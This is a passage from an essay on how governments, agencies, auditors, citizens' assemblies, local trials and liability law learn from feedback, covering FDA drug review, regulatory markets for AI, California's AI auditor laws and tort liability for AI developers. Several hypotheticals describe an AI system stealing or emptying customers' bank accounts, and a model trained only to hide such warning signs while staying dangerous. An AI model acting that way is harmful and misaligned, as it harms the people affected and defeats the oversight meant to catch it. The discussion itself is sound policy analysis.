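Hanson's side can accept most of this and still reply, with good reason, that governments also adapt to things other than the public good, such as the next election or the demands of a well-organised industry. A slow institution that pursues the wrong goals may do worse than a fast one whose goals are only somewhat wrong. Brookings defends regulation in general, but it reports that American environmental reviews of new projects take a median of 3.5 years, and it judges that for energy projects the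 delays now cost far more than the local harms the rules were meant to prevent. A company losing that much money on a procedure would probably have changed it.

The same reply can be turned into a proposal that legislators correct the target firms adapt to, by making firms liable for harm or requiring them to insure against it, and otherwise leave them alone. This is attractive where it works, but it still relies on government, the slower institution, to decide who is liable and for what. The remaining disagreement is about how often governments would set the target badly, and how much damage a bad target would do compared with none. Hanson's post can't settle this, because it gives no measurements of adaptation in either governments or firms. It also compares regulations in general with private alternatives in general, although in some cases, such as limits on lead in petrol, the alternatives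 were not very promising.

### Comparing like with like

Comparisons of this sort are easy to get wrong because, as North observed, governments tend to get the problems that buyers and sellers can't settle. Invented numbers show how misleading an average can then be:

| | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 810 of 900 (90%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 83% |
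| Governments | 70 of 100 (70%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 43% |

In the table, governments are twice as good as markets at hard problems. Markets' average in the last column is almost twice as high only because governments get so many of the hard problems. Giving those problems to markets because of the averages would make things worse. Real governments might be worse than markets at hard problems, but the averages can't show that either.

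Caplan replies to this defence in Bet On It's *Excusing the Government* by listing what governments actually do: Social Security, Medicare, schools, and restrictions on immigration and building. Most of these are hardly attempts to supply public goods that markets can't. He allows that taxes on petrol, cigarettes and alcohol are roughly the right response to external harm, but considers them a small part of what governments do. This is a fair criticism of anyone who excuses the whole record of government by pointing to lighthouses and clean air. It has less force when the question is who should control a dangerous technology, because harm to outsiders is then the main reason to consider government at all.

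Researchers can sometimes compare governments and private companies on the same task. In *Is private production of public services cheaper than public production?* (2010), Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner combined many studies of water supply and rubbish collection and found no consistent saving when private companies did the work. The comparison is reasonably fair because collecting rubbish is much the same task whoever does it. But local governments usually decided what service the companies had to provide, so the comparison doesn't test who should make decisions such as how often rubbish is collected.

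Someone also has to decide which problems to leave to markets. Farrell, in his essay for Cato Unbound, treats democracy as a "second order" method for making this choice, with people using it to assign some matters to markets, some to regulators and others to a vote. This gives democracy an important role even if markets handle most problems, but it also means the choice has all the weaknesses of political feedback. After the committee's report of 1926, American officials in effect left the use of lead in petrol to the market, and they took more than forty years to change their minds.

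## Agencies, licensed inspectors, citizens' assemblies and local trials

Democracies learn a good deal between elections, through people whom nobody elected. The United States reduced lead in petrol without holding an election about it. A scientist measured the lead, a federal agency ordered refiners to reduce it, and a court upheld the order. Expert agencies are the most familiar way to do this. A government can also license private inspectors, put a question to an assembly of randomly chosen citizens, or try a policy in one region first.

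### Expert agencies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally won't let a company sell a new drug until trials show that it works, and most of these trials assign patients to the drug at random. The agency can therefore make the comparison that nobody could make for the valve law. It also pays people to read the results, so rational ignorance is much less of a problem than it is among voters. Observation and attribution, the second and third of the five links, are far stronger than in an election.

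The fourth link, caring about the result, is lopsided because officials are more likely to be blamed for deaths a drug causes than for deaths a delay causes. Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year and kill 100 people through liver failure. If the agency approves it, doctors will report some of the liver failures, newspapers will print the victims' names, and a congressional committee may ask who signed the approval. If the agency spends another year checking, 1,000 people whom the drug would have saved will die, but their death certificates will list heart disease, and nobody will be able to say which of the year's heart patients would have lived. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another year of checks.

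The same lesson follows from the FDA's most famous success. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal, which she deserved, but reviewers get no such recognition for approving a good drug a year early.

Economists have tried to measure both kinds of mistake. After thalidomide, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove their drugs effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman estimated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the law cut the number of new drugs by more than half and harmed patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would have. The number of new drugs also fell in other countries in those years, so the law may not explain the whole fall.

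A later change in the opposite direction gives better evidence. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, which it uses to hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. They meant the second figure as an extreme upper bound, because they attributed all the harm done by drugs that companies later withdrew to faster review. But the figure leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on sale because nobody noticed the problem.

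Feedback on approved drugs is strong mainly when the harm is unusual. Thalidomide caused deformities so unusual that doctors noticed them, but extra heart attacks are harder to notice because heart attacks are already common among older patients. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

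The FDA may be too cautious about some drugs and too lax about others. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed these two errors against each other in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). The usual statistical standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. They calculated that the FDA should accept a 24% to 28% chance for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, but only a 1.2% to 1.5% chance for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

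Patients can draw attention to the harm caused by delay if they know they are waiting. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, and the agency soon announced quicker procedures. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in a 2002 study that the FDA approved drugs sooner for diseases with wealthy patient groups and more news coverage. But such pressure speeds up the approval of drugs for organised patients, who may not be those with the most to gain.

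Drug companies also press for speed, since each day of delay costs them sales. This pressure partly offsets the official's fear of blame, but it can lead to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Company fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) followed the careers of its cancer and blood-disease reviewers and found that 15 of the 26 who left later worked for or advised drug companies. People with these skills have few other employers, which weakens this as evidence of capture. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its eleven outside advisers had voted that the main trial showed it to be effective. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer. Patients' groups had also campaigned for approval, so it is hard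 to say which pressure mattered more.

An agency can also carry on with a policy it knows is a mistake. In the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*, the political scientist Margaret Levi describes how the agencies that manage the Colorado River drained its basin over a century, building costly dams to satisfy powerful farmers and cities. Poor science may explain some early decisions, but Levi argues that the agencies later ignored good evidence because of who had power over them, so better reports about the river would have changed little. She adds that agencies need a way to choose between conflicting messages, since a farmer who wants more water and a fisherman who wants a fuller river are both giving accurate feedback.

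### Licensed private inspectors

Agencies also struggle to keep up with industries that change quickly. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose creating competition among regulators. They see two gaps in how governments regulate AI. Officials lack the technical skill to write detailed rules, and when they leave the details to industry bodies, engineers end up making political choices, such as what counts as discrimination, without answering to voters.

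Their design has five steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators apply for licences, and each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several of them.
3. Every firm in the industry must hire one. Firms choose by cost and efficiency and can switch.
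4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and checks that they comply. It might collect data from a company's cars, for example, and use machine learning to find dangerous driving.
5. The government measures the results among each regulator's clients, and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark place most of their hope in step 4. Investors put billions into making AI more capable and very little into tools for controlling it. A regulator that could sell a better tool would have a reason to invent one. Of the five links, this should improve observation. It should also make it easier to change course, because a private inspector can revise a test in a week without waiting for a legislature.

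Critics object that inspectors may compete on leniency, because a firm that has to hire an inspector would often prefer the one who finds the fewest faults. This is a serious problem in existing markets. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars, and garages that failed a car were more likely to lose its owner's business.

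Hadfield and Clark reply that in their system inspectors would not compete on how well they protect the public, because any inspector that missed the government's target would lose its licence. They add that the government would have to watch perhaps five or ten inspectors instead of a thousand companies, and that honest inspectors would want to expose rivals that won clients by cheating. But they accept that the system works only if governments are willing to police the inspectors. The agencies that rated risky mortgage investments as safe before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the company's work.

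An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports both the objection and the reply. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Firms choose their inspectors in Hadfield and Clark's design, so it depends heavily on checking the inspectors' work.

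The government could do that checking for common accidents. If it allows each inspector's clients 100 serious car crashes a year and one inspector's clients have 150, chance is an unlikely explanation. Checking is much harder for rare catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its flaws. The government would set a date by which every developer of the most capable AI models must hire a licensed red-teaming company. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its tests justify "high confidence" that a model doesn't help terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts would decide what this requirement means and make it more precise as they learned.

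Suppose there are five such companies and one of them is careless. After ten years, the most likely number of biological attacks traced to any company's clients is zero, so the government would probably have no results to compare. The expert group would have to judge each company's methods instead, which requires much of the technical skill that governments lack, and that lack was the reason for the scheme. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own experts. They also warn that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies make a product, which is a problem for the most advanced AI.

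### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 the governor of California signed two laws that resemble parts of this design. The first creates "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing risk. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing these organisations and procedures for removing them. The agency must consider whether an organisation has qualified staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. A company may pay for its own assessment, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

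The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". An early draft gave developers a strong reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not settle it.

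The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires for its AI systems. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting these audits from that date. Auditors must not check their own work, and each report must describe what they were unable to examine. They may not punish employees who report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, which does less to discourage them from pleasing a future employer.

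| | Hadfield and Clark's design | The two California laws |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety outcome | The government sets one | None |
| Hiring an inspector | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| How the state judges inspectors | By results among their clients | By expertise, independence and conduct |
| Inspector's power over clients | Sets requirements and can impose penalties | Reports faults and suggests remedies |

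California has therefore begun to build a profession of AI auditors, but not a regulatory market. The audit report under AB 1405 goes to the company that paid for it, and SB 813 requires verification organisations to report yearly on their methods and finances, but not on how the models they assessed have performed. If a careless auditor approves a dangerous system, the state may learn of it only through a complaint or an accident. Other laws could later make audits compulsory, and having rules for auditors already in place would then help.

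### Bringing different views into contact

Inspectors can measure whether a technology meets a target, but somebody has to choose the target, and people disagree about it. Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that democracy has an advantage with problems like this. In Mindscape's *Henry Farrell on Democracy as a Problem-Solving Mechanism*, Farrell compares a hard problem to a rugged landscape, much like Alchian's mound of rocks. People who think alike tend to get stuck on the same low peak, but someone who sees the problem differently may know about a higher one.

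At a chemical plant, for instance, an engineer knows how the valve should work, a night-shift worker knows his colleagues switch off the alarm because it keeps ringing, and a neighbour knows the air smells on Tuesdays. Prices would reflect little of this knowledge. In a hierarchy, the worker might keep quiet for fear of his boss. Farrell and Shalizi think democracy does better because it makes people with different aims deal with each other as rough equals, and arguing brings out facts that nobody had put together. Farrell also draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that ordinary people know how a problem affects their lives, while experts may understand its less obvious causes.

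This argument describes what democracy can do when it works well. Members of real legislatures often talk past each other, and Farrell said on Mindscape that he and Shalizi had been "a little bit too enthusiastic" about democracy compared with its rivals. He now wants researchers to find out which kinds of democratic discussion solve problems.

The organiser of a citizens' assembly invites people at random, usually adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members hear from experts on several sides, discuss the question for days or months, and make recommendations. The evidence suggests that ordinary people can handle technical subjects under these conditions. In 2017 South Korea's government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, which President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel. After studying the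 question for about a month, 59.5% voted to finish them, and the government did so. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas invited random samples of their customers to spend a weekend discussing energy. The share willing to pay more for renewable power rose from about half to 84%. Texas later became the leading American state for wind power, though its windy plains and a state law were also major causes.

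These cases show that people learn and change their minds. It is harder to show that they reach better decisions, because nobody can observe what would have happened if South Korea had abandoned the reactors. The organisers' choice of experts and questions could also influence the result.

Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han think that people who want to make AI more democratic have paid far too much attention to citizens' assemblies. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell objects that an assembly can show what the public might think but has no authority to act. No voter chose its members, and nobody can remove them. In 2023, OpenAI invited proposals for democratic ways to set rules for its systems, but said that the results would not bind it. It asked about matters such as how a chatbot should treat public figures, but not about who should decide when to release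 a new model or who should get the profits. Farrell doesn't think the people behind such projects are insincere. He suggests that assemblies appeal to engineers because a small group that stands for a large one resembles the simplified models they build every day.

A government can easily ignore an assembly's proposals. French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". Its 150 members produced 149 proposals in 2020. He rejected three immediately, and his government dropped or weakened many others. When the members met again to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

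Assemblies therefore mainly help with observation, since they collect what different people know, and add little to the power to change course. Most also dissolve after a few months, so their members never have to face the results of their recommendations. Farrell and Han put more hope in lasting groups, such as parties, unions and patients' associations, whose members have interests at stake and expect to deal with each other again. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a case in which surgeons, patients and donors' families argued for a decade over the formula that decides which American patients get a donated kidney, and reached a compromise that most could accept. That is slow for people who need a kidney, and would be very slow for AI. A quicker remedy is to make an assembly permanent. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a standing citizens' council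 that chooses topics for assemblies and checks what parliament does with their advice.

### Trying a policy in one place

Local trials are especially useful for working out what a policy caused, because a region that tries it first can be compared with regions that haven't. They also limit the damage from a mistake. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic statement of this idea in 1932, when he dissented from a US Supreme Court decision striking down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. He wrote that a state could act as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

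American states sometimes learn from each other. *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), by Craig Volden, found that they tended to copy the children's health insurance programmes of states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. But Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied how more than 700 policies spread between states, and found that since 2000 the best predictor of whether one state copies another has been whether their politics are similar. A good trial may also change nothing in the place that ran it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), by DellaVigna, Kim and Elizabeth Linos, followed up 73 randomised trials that American cities had run, mostly of small changes to letters and other messages. The cities adopted only 27% of the changes, and the strength of the evidence made little difference to which ones they adopted.

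Voters may also refuse to start a trial that would be worth running. Bruno Strulovici proved a result of this kind in *Learning While Voting* (2010), and an example with three voters shows why. Ana, Ben and Cleo farm beside the same canal and vote on whether to let a computer control the water. Each independently has an even chance of gaining $100 a year from the change or losing $400 a year. A one-year trial would show who gains and who loses. They would then vote on whether to keep the system for another 20 years.

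During the trial year, each can expect to lose $150 on average. If Ana could decide for her own farm alone, the trial would still be well worth it. She would keep the system only if she gained, which is worth an average of $50 a year, or $1,000 over 20 years. But the majority decides for all three:

| What the trial shows | Chance | Majority's decision | Ana's result each year |
|---|---|---|---|
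| Ana and at least one other gain | 3/8 | Keep the system | +$100 |
| Only Ana gains | 1/8 | Drop it | $0 |
| Only Ana loses | 1/8 | Keep it | −$400 |
| Ana and at least one other lose | 3/8 | Drop it | $0 |

On average, Ana now loses $12.50 a year after the trial, or $250 over 20 years, on top of her expected $150 loss during it. Ben and Cleo face the same odds, so all three vote against the trial. Strulovici calls the second row "winner frustration", because Ana has found something good and cannot keep it, and the third row the "loser trap". Both make learning less valuable to a voter than to someone who can choose for herself.

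If each farmer had a veto over keeping the system, they would keep it only when all three gained. The trial would then be worth $100 to each farmer, and they would all vote for it. Under majority rule, they therefore reject a trial that could have benefited everyone. In Strulovici's own model, people learn at different times whether they gain, and the group still gives up too soon. The problem grows with the number of voters because each has less control. A veto would not work for a whole country, because somebody nearly always loses, but compensating the losers can help if the winners gain enough to pay for it.

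This result favours markets for goods that people can choose separately, such as washing machines. But people who live beside a chemical plant can be in a loser trap without any vote on how its owner runs it.

Letting each region decide for itself makes the groups smaller but creates another problem, which Steven Callander and Bård Harstad analyse in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015). Suppose two states are each considering a trial of rules for delivery robots. If they try similar rules, each can learn from the other, but each would also like to wait and let the other make the mistakes. In the model, a state can discourage this by choosing rules that suit its neighbour so badly that the neighbour has to run its own trial. The states' policies end up too different, and they learn less from each other than they could.

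Callander and Harstad propose that the central government let the states experiment first and later impose a single policy on all of them. A state that wants its own rules adopted then has a reason to experiment and to choose rules its neighbours could accept. This works only if the central government can be trusted to wait for the results and base its choice on them. If it acts too early, the country loses the benefit of the trials. States also have little reason to search for a good policy if the central government simply picks the one its political allies use.

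Even an ideal federation could not test every technology locally. A city can try driverless taxis because the cars stay on its roads, and a state can try AI tutors in twenty schools. But if a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, people everywhere can copy them within hours. Other technologies spread by themselves. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so mosquitoes released in one country could carry it into the next. If a government put particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, they would drift around the world. A local trial of any of these would violate Brandeis's condition, because it would expose people who never agreed to take part.

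Trials of some other technologies stay local but don't show the effect that matters. If one town lets employers use AI to screen job applicants, people the system wrongly rejects can look for work in the next town. They would have nowhere else to apply if every employer in the country used the same system, and a trial in a single town would not show how serious that is.

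## Liability, insurance and prediction markets

Inspections and local trials give a government information that it then has to act on, whereas liability puts pressure directly on the company. If the owner of a chemical plant expects to pay for every house that an explosion would destroy, he has a reason to find out whether a safety valve is worth fitting, even if no inspector ever visits. An insurer would charge him for the danger each year, before any explosion. A prediction market would put a price on the likely effects of a valve law before the legislature voted on it. All three can turn a harm that is distant or falls on strangers into a sum of money that matters to somebody today. But somebody has to work out the right sum, which is harder when causes are complex.

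### Making the owner pay

Suppose the valve costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 2% to 1%, and an explosion would do $300 million of damage to the neighbours. The valve then prevents an average of $3 million of damage a year, so it is worth fitting.

Courts can get the owner to fit the valve in two ways. Under strict liability, he pays for any harm the plant causes, however careful he was. Spending $1 million on the valve would cut the damages he can expect to pay from an average of $6 million a year to $3 million, so fitting it saves him money. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than the court thinks he should have. If the court expects a valve, he will fit one and owe nothing.

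Courts need less information under strict liability than under the negligence rule, as the economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only that the plant caused the harm and how much harm it did. The owner, who knows his plant best, decides what to fix. Under the negligence rule, the court has to work out how much care was worth taking, which requires much the same knowledge as writing a safety regulation.

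The rules also affect how much of a dangerous activity goes on. Say the plant earns $2 million a year before the cost of the valve and any damages. Even with the valve, it causes an average of $3 million of harm a year, so society would be better off if it closed. Under strict liability, the owner would lose money and close it. Under the negligence rule, he fits the valve, pays no damages for the remaining explosions and makes $1 million a year.

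Regulation is sometimes better than liability. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four questions: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits a case like a fall on a shop's wet floor. The shopkeeper knows the state of the floor and can probably afford the damages, and the customer knows whom to sue. Liability also costs less to run here, because courts act only after somebody falls, whereas inspectors would have to visit every shop. Shavell thinks serious hazards to health and the environment need regulation.

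Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows how two of these problems combine. In the model, a firm decides how much care to take by counting only the harm it could afford to pay for, multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. If a leak would do $100 million of harm, the firm has $40 million and the chance of a suit is one half, the firm takes only as much care as if the leak would cost $20 million.

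Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator in the model can't tell which plants are more dangerous, so he sets one standard to suit the average plant. The safest plants then spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. Using regulation and liability together is often best, because a modest standard sets a minimum for everyone and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous plants to do more. But liability adds nothing to regulation if firms have few enough assets or are unlikely enough to be sued.

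### Proving who caused the harm

Even a rich company pays nothing if its victims can't prove that it caused their injuries. Courts usually require them to show that the company more likely than not caused them, and this rule can produce strange results when causes are complex.

Suppose 100 people in a district would normally get a certain cancer, and pollution from a factory raises the number to 130. The chance that the factory caused any one patient's illness is 30 in 130, or 23%. No patient can show a chance above 50%, so the factory pays nothing for the 30 cancers it caused. If the pollution instead caused 150 extra cases, the chance would be 60%. All 250 patients could then win, and the factory would pay for 100 cancers it didn't cause.

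Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which the factory pays each patient in proportion to the chance that it caused the illness. In the first case it would pay 23% of the losses of all 130 patients, which equals the full cost of 30 cancers. Its owner would have the right incentive even if nobody learned which 30 people the factory had made ill. But many more people could sue, and most of the money would go to people the factory had not harmed. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) surveys the case for each rule.

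Under proportional liability, a court doesn't have to determine which cancers the pollution caused, but it still has to know that the pollution caused about 30 rather than 3 or 60. If researchers cannot separate the factory's effect from that of smoking or traffic, the court has no reliable percentage to use.

American courts applied a similar idea to DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriages. A large trial found in 1953 that it didn't prevent them. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES in pregnancy, and none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Because the cancer was so rare at that age, eight patients were enough to reveal the cause.

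However, the daughters could seldom prove which company had made the pills. Perhaps 200 companies had sold DES, their pills were very similar, and pharmacies had thrown away their records. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a daughter sue companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each had to pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. If 1,000 women each have a claim worth $1 million, a company with 20% of the market pays $200 million, about what it would have paid if every woman could prove which company made her mother's pills.

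Market-share liability suited DES because the companies sold the same drug. Shavell points out that market shares are the wrong basis for dividing liability when some versions of a product are safer than others, because a company that made its version safer would still pay as if it hadn't. Courts have mostly refused to apply the rule to products that vary in this way.

The long delay also made liability a weaker deterrent for the companies. By the time of the *Sindell* ruling, many of the managers who had decided to sell DES must have retired. Even a company that plans ahead gives little weight to such distant costs. At an interest rate of 7%, $1 billion of damages in 30 years is equivalent to $131 million today.

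Dividing damages by market share does not help when causes interact. Suppose the ten factories whose combined waste killed the fish share $10 million of damages equally, so that each pays $1 million. One of them could have saved the fish by treating its waste for $3 million, but it would have avoided only $1 million in damages. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can work better. If the court decides that this factory alone should have treated its waste, the factory owes the whole $10 million, which gives it good reason to treat the waste. But the court then has to know which factory could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The ten could also solve the problem themselves by sharing the cost of treatment, if they can agree.

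### Evidence against AI developers

Because victims must prove which model was used to harm them, liability can encourage an AI developer to take the riskier course. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of criminals who use a model for a cyberattack. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its records may show that the criminals used it. If it has published the model's weights, anyone can run a copy privately, and the victims will struggle to show which model the criminals used. The developer is therefore less likely to pay for harm if it publishes the weights, even though it then has less control over misuse. Under a negligence rule, it at least has to consider that a jury may think publishing them was careless.

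Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks judges can handle much of the uncertainty about causes. They already relax the rules of proof when strict rules would leave a whole class of victims without a remedy. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident follows, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan would also let juries infer carelessness from a model's behavior if it did something plainly unacceptable, such as stealing. The victim would not need to explain how the model works, just as nobody has to explain how a driver's brain works to show that he drove badly.

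This makes it easier for victims to win without making the answer more accurate. If a jury applied Calabresi's reasoning to the polluting factory, it might make the factory pay for all 130 cancers. Causes may be just as uncertain in suits over chatbots. A suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that Raine already had a mental illness.

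The suit also shows that liability can make a company's conduct easier to observe, because lawyers who have to prove carelessness look for documents about how the company made its decisions. However, the fear of being sued may discourage a company from creating those documents. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, future victims can use the results as evidence, and the developer may have to pay punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for knowingly taking the risk. A developer that never runs the test may be safer in court. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI, because society relies on developers to discover most of the risks. He therefore concludes that liability alone is not enough, and that the government or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

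### Harm too large to pay for

A firm or person is judgement-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes, so liability does not fully deter it. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year. Suppose also that a safety measure would halve the risk for $50 million a year. It would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year but save the firm only $5 million a year, so a firm that cared only about money would reject it.

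Once the harm exceeds a firm's assets, the firm has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm gets, because a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt it just as a $5 trillion one would.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in this situation, because a careful firm can escape paying altogether. He imagines a developer with $5 billion that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes:

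| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus average harm | Cost plus average damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. A negligence rule helps if a court would excuse a developer that had adopted the advanced programme. The developer would then adopt it, because it costs $50 million, less than the $60 million the developer expects to lose with the basic one. But the developer would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme, even if that were the only way to escape liability, because it could choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy at an expected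 cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan says the negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but on his figures the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one. Shavell had already reached the general result that a negligence rule also fails once a firm's assets are far enough below the harm.

Shavell lists several remedies. The law can make a richer partner, such as a parent company, share the liability. It can also require a minimum level of assets, threaten managers with prison or regulate the activity directly. Another remedy is a yearly tax equal to the expected harm. The $10 billion firm could never pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but it could pay a tax of $1 billion, at least for a few years. If it couldn't earn enough to keep paying, that would suggest that its work was not worth the risk. But officials would need to know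 the yearly risk to set the tax. If it were 0.02% instead of 0.1%, the right tax would be $200 million, and decades without a disaster would do little to show which figure was correct.

### Punishing the warning signs

Another response is to make firms pay more for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk through punitive damages in cases where they can still pay.

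Suppose an AI system empties some customers' bank accounts and does $10 million of damage before its developer stops it. Under Weil's proposal, the court would ask how likely such an incident was to become a catastrophe and add damages for that risk. The incident is much like a near miss, except that someone must have been harmed for anyone to sue.

To make the $10 billion firm bear the whole expected harm of $1 billion a year, the court must charge $5 billion per incident if there is a 20% chance of one each year. The firm can pay that. But if the yearly chance is 5%, the court must charge $20 billion, twice what the firm is worth. The proposal therefore works only if a dangerous system usually causes smaller accidents first. Weil accepts this limit, writing in a discussion on GreaterWrong that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones.

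Firms might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A developer could train its model to leave bank accounts alone, which would remove the warning but leave the model just as likely to do something far worse. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger and replies that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one, so that a firm gains most from precautions that reduce both. This is the right principle, but to apply it a jury would have to judge how a system that stole money might have caused a catastrophe that never happened. Experts disagree about that, and no past cases settle it.

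American law is also an obstacle. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. Punitive damages of $5 billion for a $10 million loss would be 500 times the compensation. Damages that large would also give a developer a strong reason to hide small incidents that other developers could learn from.

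Weil wants to combine these damages with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares the most advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for any resulting harm even if they were careful. Ramakrishnan objects that AI developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. If a published model lets thousands of companies find flaws in their software, its developer earns little from this but, under strict liability, would pay for every crime the model assisted. This might discourage a release that did more good than harm.

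Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how large a role liability should play. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, who saw liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Besides lawsuits, Weil's framework would require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk.

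### How a premium works

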